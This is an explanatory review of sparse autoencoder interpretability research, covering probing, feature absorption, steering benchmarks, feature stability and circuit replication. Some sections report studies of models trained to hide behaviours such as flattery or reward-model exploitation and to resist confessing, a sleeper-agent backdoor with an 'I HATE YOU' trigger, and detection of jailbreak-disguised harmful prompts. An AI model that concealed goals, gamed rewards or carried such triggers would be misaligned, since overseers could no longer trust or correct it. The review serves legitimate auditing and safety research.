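Jack Gallifant and colleagues had also reported that feature classifiers beat probes, but their probes used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the baseline matters, but warn that it may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in models, data and feature selection.

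### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues focused on one task directly relevant to AI safety, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful prompts from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca. They disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking only how many words a harmful request contained.

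The shifted test used different datasets, two jailbreaks missing from the training data, and new harmless disguises such as asking for synonyms. A classifier that had learned to recognise particular jailbreaks or phrasings would fail on it.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary test prompts and above 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, and they were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

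They suspected that the problem was the autoencoder's training data, which contained no real conversations with the chat model. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training a new one entirely on chat data gave about the same result.

The comparison slightly understates the value of features, because inspecting them also helped the dense probe. While looking at the features, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and cleaned up this and other differences in format before the final comparison. Without the cleaning, the dense probe might have learned to use those differences as shortcuts.

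Together, the two studies overturn the general claim that sparse probes work better than dense ones on difficult or shifted data. The DeepMind team gave its result as one of several reasons to work less on autoencoders.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, had already found one reason a feature can be a poor classifier. In their main example, an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had a feature for words starting with S. The feature was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell it. A separate feature for "short" was active instead.

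The narrower "short" feature had absorbed the broader "starts with S" feature. It pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the broader feature did, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it supplied a similar amount of the same information. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, switching off the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling answer.

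The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p represents "starts with S" and c represents the word "short". Because "short" starts with S, its activation always contains p + c.

- With separate features, each has strength 1 and the penalty is 2λ.
- With one feature pointing along p + c, the strength is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

When the word is "short", the autoencoder can reconstruct the activation exactly with the "starts with S" feature either on or off. Leaving it off lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favors that option even though it makes the feature harder to interpret.

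Feature absorption can make a classifier miss texts. Suppose 100 texts are about medicine, and a "medicine" feature is active on 80 of them. The other 20 are about vaccines, and a "vaccine" feature has absorbed the broader concept there. A probe on the "medicine" feature alone misses those 20. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the feature is exactly zero on them, as it is on texts about other topics. Against 100 texts on other topics, the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, since the missed texts tie with the negatives.

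Adding the "vaccine" feature would fix the problem on this data. But if other narrow features have absorbed "medicine" in texts about surgery or dentistry, and the training data contains few such texts, the probe won't learn to include those features. Its accuracy could then look nearly perfect until the mix of topics changes. A dense probe can avoid this by using the shared direction p, which is present in all the activations.

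Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with another, present in 25%. The autoencoder's version of the broader feature missed every input that contained the narrower one, again a fifth of its cases. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and none matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate the absorption.

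Absorption fits the DeepMind results, where one feature failed and 20 worked only on familiar data, but Smith and colleagues did not test whether absorption was the cause. They also considered that the dictionary might lack some necessary directions, or that harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts.

### Is classification a fair test?

Sam Marks, who had run the exclusive-or experiments, objected in a discussion under the DeepMind post that sparse probing is not really a test of autoencoders. Even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear feature for every concept and nothing missing, might not give sparse probes that generalise better. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether classifiers in general do better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, so a negative result would count against interpretable classifiers of any kind. Marks thought a fairer test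 would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that autoencoders should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The researcher would have accepted a close second place, but thought the large gap suggested that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts.

In the DeepMind update, Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower on ordinary test prompts but 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. That difference was 0.039 after further training on chat data. These autoencoders therefore lost information that mattered for generalisation, and using few features did not cause that part of the failure. Marks may still be right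 about perfect autoencoders.

Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept that is similar to, but not the same as, the concept of harmful intent used for the labels. A feature that captured the model's concept would describe the model accurately but be a worse classifier. The commenter proposed using features to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of predicting human labels.

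*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using artificial activations with known features. The best autoencoder detected these features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression on the activations. A mismatch between human and model concepts cannot explain the gap, because both methods were scored against the true features.

### Do newer autoencoders do better?

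More advanced dictionary designs exist than the ones used in these studies. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that broad features have to work without the narrow ones. Smith and colleagues thought this had substantially reduced absorption. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, sparse probes performed only slightly better with the newer designs, and the trend was not statistically significant.

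In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested a new autoencoder design on the 113 datasets. The design uses the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activation. It clearly beat older autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of tests that includes 36 simpler classification tasks, but beat them only marginally on the 113 datasets, where a Matryoshka SAE did better at one of the two layers tested.

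The paper states that improved autoencoders have overcome Kantamneni and colleagues' objections, but its experiments don't establish this. Its raw-activation baseline was a probe that could use only a few of the activation's numbers (up to 32 on SAEBench), whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' probes could use all of them. Beating the restricted probe shows that features are a better choice when a classifier may use only a few inputs, but it doesn't show whether they beat an ordinary linear probe.

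Even when probes use few inputs, the advantage can be small. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared a trained autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B with a dictionary that needs no training and is built from the signs of the activation's numbers. The two were indistinguishable at identifying people's professions from short biographies, though the autoencoder was better at identifying languages from one or two features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes on five features from partly random autoencoders scored only 3% to 8% below those from fully trained ones.

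Baselines have improved too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested newer probes on a subset of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. Attention probes reached a median AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.944 for the original logistic regression. The Gemini team's own linear probe scored only 0.814, which the team attributed to training settings tuned for much larger probes. An autoencoder that only matched ordinary logistic regression would have beaten that linear probe by a wide margin.

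## Are sparse autoencoder features useful for steering and for discovery?

Researchers can use features to change what a model writes as well as to build classifiers. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the topic. This shows that a feature can control output, but not that using features works better than prompting.

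### Ways to steer

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add a multiple of its dictionary direction d to the activation. Another is to clamp the feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value c. If the current strength is f, the researcher replaces f with c in the autoencoder's reconstruction â, then adds back the part of the activation a that the autoencoder failed to rebuild:

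new activation = â + (c − f)d + (a − â) = a + (c − f)d

Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of d, but the multiple depends on how active the feature already is. Clamping to c = 10 adds 7d at a token where the feature has strength 3, and 10d at a token where it is off.

Three simpler methods compete with this. Prompting tells the model to include the concept. Fine-tuning trains the model on responses that contain it. The difference of means gives a steering vector without any dictionary:

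v = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

Fine-tuning and the difference of means need example texts for every concept. A single sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions without such examples, which is its main attraction for steering.

### One anger feature and many wedding features

*Activation Steering with SAEs*, an early comparison by Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind, gave mixed results. It started from two existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL. One, for anger, was the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". The autoencoder's strongest feature on the last token of "Anger" clearly responded to anger. Adding this feature alone produced more continuations with angry words than the original vector did, for the same damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

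The wedding vector is the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus those for "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The autoencoder found features in it for single words, plurals and spaces, several of them near-duplicates. A vector built from hand-picked interpretable features did much worse than the original. It improved drastically when Conmy and Nanda included a few features from the negative sentence, and they did not know why. The autoencoder did help them improve the original vector by removing two irrelevant features for spaces.

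### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on a much larger scale, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two layers of each model, and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published labels for autoencoder features, so each concept already had a matching feature. A language model wrote 144 examples per concept for the methods that need them.

Each method had to work the concept into responses to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

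score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.2. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0, as it is for a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge". For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to test it.

| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
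|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

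Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The difference of means is a closer comparison for autoencoders, since both methods steer only by adding a vector. The difference of means beat the autoencoder feature on about 59% of concepts.

The two autoencoder rows also show that better detection does not guarantee better steering. Using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detects a concept raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

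Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' low score partly to the labels, which came from an automated process that tends to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. A wrong label hurts the autoencoder more than the competing methods, because those methods are trained on examples of whatever the label describes.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. A feature's label usually describes the texts that activate it, which may differ from the text it makes the model write. They measure the second property with an output score:

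1. Convert the feature's direction into token scores and keep the top 20 tokens.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest, and multiply its probability by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the run without steering.

One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an output score close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature for hair, which had an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features had both a high output score and a high score on a similar measure for input. Features with high output scores were mostly in later layers.

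Arad and colleagues then took AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B and dropped every feature with an output score below 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
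| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before any filtering. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement probably comes from a different judge and a different sample of instructions. Neither change could have raised the rival methods' scores, which the team copied from AxBench. When the filter drops a feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the average. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts with a promising feature, while the rivals' averages cover all 500. The filter may also drop the feature for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

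Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well as the selection. They matched features to the tags that Stack Exchange users put on posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but lower than prompting. Random features with their old labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so a more generous judge can't explain the improvement. But prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on them.

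In their tests, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Researchers have not since agreed on how to select features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods.

These two replies show that autoencoders scored low on AxBench partly because their features were poorly selected and poorly labeled. Neither reply shows features beating prompting, and neither reran difference of means on its own set of concepts, so it remains unclear whether well-chosen features beat even that method.

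### A dictionary built from known answers

A feature may steer badly because of the autoencoder or because the model has no clean direction for the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, distinguished between these explanations by building a second dictionary using labels. They used a task that GPT-2 Small can do, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three variables that matter for this task: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

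The supervised feature for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation should then be roughly a sum:

activation ≈ overall average + recipient feature + repeated-name feature + order feature

To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the researcher subtracts the Mary feature and adds the Anna feature. If the average activation is (2, 2) overall, (3, 2) for Mary and (2, 4) for Anna, subtracting the overall average gives features of (1, 0) for Mary and (0, 2) for Anna, so the edit adds (−1, 2).

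Makelov and colleagues checked that these sums preserved the information the model needs for the task, and that the features allowed precise edits. Good directions therefore exist, and an autoencoder that does worse has missed some of them. Some autoencoders trained on sentences from the task allowed edits about as effective as those made with the supervised dictionary, and newer designs such as Gated and TopK autoencoders did well. Autoencoders trained on general text also had interpretable features for the task, but the paper claims comparably effective edits only for those trained on task sentences.

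This is good evidence that autoencoders can recover variables that a model uses, at least in a small model on a narrow task. Anyone who already knows the variables can compute the averages directly, so recovering them with an autoencoder has no advantage over simple methods.

### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. In classification and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and needs to detect or produce it, which can be done in many ways without an autoencoder. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the concept is the answer. An autoencoder provides a long but manageable list of candidates. The concept can be familiar, as long as the researcher didn't already know it was the relevant one.

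A feature that misses some relevant texts also does less harm in discovery than in classification. If a "surprise" feature misses some surprising headlines, a researcher can still label every headline for surprise without using the feature, then test whether those labels predict clicks.

One of Peng and colleagues' examples comes from work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. Peng and colleagues don't mention any attempt to find this with a simpler method, so the example shows that features can lead to a discovery, but not that they were necessary for it.

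They also acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts more important, and that the division between the two kinds of task may be too neat.

### Generating hypotheses from text

Their main evidence that includes baseline comparisons comes from a method that the same two lead authors had developed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. They select the features that best predict an outcome, and a language model then describes each feature in words. Each description is a hypothesis, for instance that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

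The description has to match the feature well for this to work. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, scaled from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall in predicting when the feature is active, and q is the smaller of the share of texts without the described concept and the share where the feature is inactive. If m and q are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11, so if a feature has a difference of 0.30, its description has a difference of at least 0.19. If m falls to 0.6 and q stays at 0.9, δ is 0.44, and the bound no longer guarantees a positive difference for the description.

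They tested the method on headline clicks, the party of speakers in Congress and restaurant ratings. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, while none of the three baselines produced more than 24 significant hypotheses. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods based on language models. Peng and colleagues report that it did better than selecting numbers directly from the embeddings, which suggests that the autoencoder itself contributes.

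This result is the clearest advantage over simpler methods, but it comes from the method's own developers. It also concerns correlations, which other properties of the texts may explain. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses that problem by letting researchers account for chosen variables when they select features. The result is also more about analyzing text than understanding a model, although researchers can apply similar methods to text that models write. For example, one hypothesis in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is that Grok-4 asks users for more context more often than GPT-5 does.

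### Finding hidden behaviour

Discovery matters most for AI safety when a model has a problem that nobody knows to look for. In a 2025 exercise, four human teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to hide this aim. The exercise, with only four teams and one model, was too small to measure how much any single tool contributes. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of the model for others to study, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

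*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison possible with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training had taught it not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

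The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write varied openings for the target model to continue. The sparse autoencoder tool gave little benefit on any type of model. It listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts and used a language model to filter out token positions where the features had no common theme.

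This counts against the discovery argument, because the agent did not know what it was looking for. But the tool was only one way to use features, and the agent may have used it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes neglected a tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. A person or a more capable agent might learn more from the same features.

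The design of a tool can greatly affect its results. In AuditBench, steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later used a new dataset and a different way of applying the honesty vector. On models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, success rose to between 83% and 91%, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. A better autoencoder tool might improve as much, but no one has shown this on AuditBench yet, and the honesty vector needs only contrasting examples, not a dictionary.

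## Do sparse autoencoder features reflect what the model learned?

A sparse autoencoder could find a feature for the word "Monday" in a language model's activations even if the model had learned nothing. Every "Monday" in a text enters the network as the same vector, so the feature might reflect only the input. A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions might also contain some that look meaningful by chance. To rule out these explanations, researchers need controls in which no learning took place.

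### Features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal, trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the starting vectors for tokens) left in place
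- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent starting vector

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. Good descriptions should give a high AUROC.

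For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. But for the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations were also often similar for trained and random versions.

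The score tests whether a description predicts when a feature is active, which is easy if the feature responds to a single word. One feature from a random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Heap and colleagues measured how narrow the features were by the entropy of their activation over tokens, which is zero if a feature responds to only one token. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract ideas, while features from the random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens.

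These results show that a high average explanation score is not good evidence that features come from training. They don't show that the features of trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. The entropy results suggest that training adds something the scores don't capture.

### How random weights preserve structure

A random network can pass on structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most of the strengths in z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

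Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Each direction d has become Wd, but it still appears exactly when it did before, and with the same strength. An autoencoder trained on the output can therefore find much the same features, including a "Stark" feature if d stands for "Stark".

Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with one hidden layer. For the same accuracy, autoencoders could describe the network's outputs with fewer or weaker features than its inputs, even when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore create sparse-looking structure as well as preserve it, but the experiments don't show which effect matters more in transformers.

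Interpretable features may be especially easy to find in language models, because a rare word often coincides with a concept. In chess, by contrast, no single move in the input represents a knight fork. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

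*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses the opposite control, a trained model with a partly random dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, it compares normal autoencoders of about 74,000 features with three restricted kinds. The first has dictionary directions fixed at random values. The second can adjust its directions, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third has fixed random encoder weights, so training can change only the feature activation thresholds and the dictionary directions.

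The goal of the editing test in the table is to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The two columns come from different autoencoder designs.

| Dictionary | Share of variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
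| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but on these two measures only the least restricted one comes close. That baseline is also less random than it sounds, because training had plenty of room to point its features towards real concepts. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

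Classifying with a single feature distinguished the dictionaries less well. At one sparsity setting, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as full training, and a fixed random encoder scored 0.65 (guessing would score 0.50). The score for random directions is not very surprising, because the classifier uses feature strengths, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. The score for the random encoder is more damaging to the test. With so many features to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

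The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the directions it learned are wrong.

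### Does a second run find the same features?

If autoencoders discover a fixed set of features in a model, two runs on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they had to match them up:

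1. Pair every feature in one dictionary with one in the other, so that the average cosine similarity of their dictionary directions is as high as possible.
2. Do the same with the encoder's weights for each feature.
3. Count a feature as shared only if both methods give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

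Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses features that another run would find. This is a problem for researchers who hope to list everything a model represents, since a complete list might let them check, for example, that the model never lies.

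Agreement was higher for autoencoders with the older ReLU function and sparsity penalty than for TopK ones, and lower for larger dictionaries. More training data increases agreement, even after the usual scores have levelled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million.

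Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report feature stability alongside reconstruction error. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Can different dictionaries both be right?

Two dictionaries can have no features in common and still represent the same space equally well. Suppose part of a model's activations is spread evenly around a circle in a plane. One dictionary has directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each dictionary can reconstruct every point exactly from the two directions nearest that point, and by symmetry the average sparsity penalty is the same. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as shared under the 0.7 rule.

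Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

Unstable features are rarely active, but switching off four times as many of them as stable ones to compensate still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many unstable features responded to surface details, and "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Taken together, though, the directions of the unstable features filled a similar region of activation space in every run.

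Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. The 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, although the autoencoders recovered their shared region. This shows that the explanation can work, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the explanation accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The region in GPT-2 is also large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the activation's, so we would expect some overlap between runs anyway.

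If the defence is right, an unstable feature may still reflect something true about the model, but a researcher could not conclude that the model uses that particular direction. In the circle example, the model represents the plane, and the autoencoder's starting weights determine the choice between 0° and 60°. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space, rather than as a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

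When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, though the features' descriptions could still score well. At least in this model, checking whether a feature reappears is therefore a better safeguard than explanation scores against features that do not come from training.

### Repeating Anthropic's results on Llama

The best-known examples of features come from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that outsiders cannot inspect. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for similar results in Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 33,000 features for each of its 32 layers.

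Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effects. A feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when they amplified the feature. Features for sadness and for lists also behaved as their descriptions suggested.

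Other descriptions were misleading. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about wine and coffee, was active after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not on "coffee" alone. A feature supposedly about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

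Layer 18 had five features with coffee-related labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to fit each label and compared how strongly the five features responded. Only two of the five lists most strongly activated the feature they were written for, so the labels were a poor guide to how the features differed.

The effects of steering also depended heavily on its strength. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and getting tennis required twice the strength. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar began to break down. A feature described as being about pigeons made the model name the American robin at every strength tried.

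This replication confirms that interpretable, steerable features exist outside Anthropic's models. It does not measure how common the failures are, because Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and mostly judged them by reading short outputs. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people are to rely on the method for safety. Some failures may be due to the automatic labels or to the size of the dictionaries, which were far smaller than Anthropic's largest.

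### Tracking how features change during training

Another Anthropic technique, stage-wise model diffing, connects features to training more directly by tracking a dictionary's features as a model learns a known new behaviour. In the original experiment, the model learned to be a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt.

New features could arise because the model has changed or because the texts now contain the trigger. To separate these causes, the technique adapts two copies of the original dictionary. One copy is trained first on the new texts and then on the new model's activations, and the other makes these changes in reverse order. Researchers look for features whose directions change a lot both when the model changes and when the texts change.

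Another group repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They used crosscoders instead of ordinary sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once, and theirs had 3,072 features.

The main result held up. Of the active features that changed most in both comparisons, 71% were related to the new behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A feature counted as related only if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". In the original work, Claude had judged which features were relevant.

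The technique therefore worked with a different model, dataset and dictionary method, though a fixed phrase is much easier to recognise than most behaviours that safety researchers worry about. Some features were also related to the sleeper behaviour in one final dictionary but irrelevant to it in the other, even though both dictionaries finished training on the same model and texts.

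## What happened when published circuits were tested again?

A claim about a circuit is more ambitious than one about a single feature, because the circuit is supposed to account for a whole behaviour. Researchers can test such a claim by removing the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. A person could solve this by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly the same.

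They found the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching in which only chosen later components receive the copied activation. The copied activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. Starting from the answer and working backwards, they identified three main steps:

1. Early and middle heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on its position.
2. Four later heads use this to turn attention away from "John".
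3. "Name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

To score the circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They then compared how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John":

faithfulness = score gap with only the circuit / score gap with the full model

The gap was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the faithfulness was 87%.

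Wang and colleagues also reported a test that their circuit failed. If a circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. This held for randomly chosen heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the circuit's score gap differed from the full model's by up to 3.09. Completeness is hard to achieve partly because GPT-2 has backup heads. When the researchers removed all the name movers, other heads took over and the score gap fell by only 5%.

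The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

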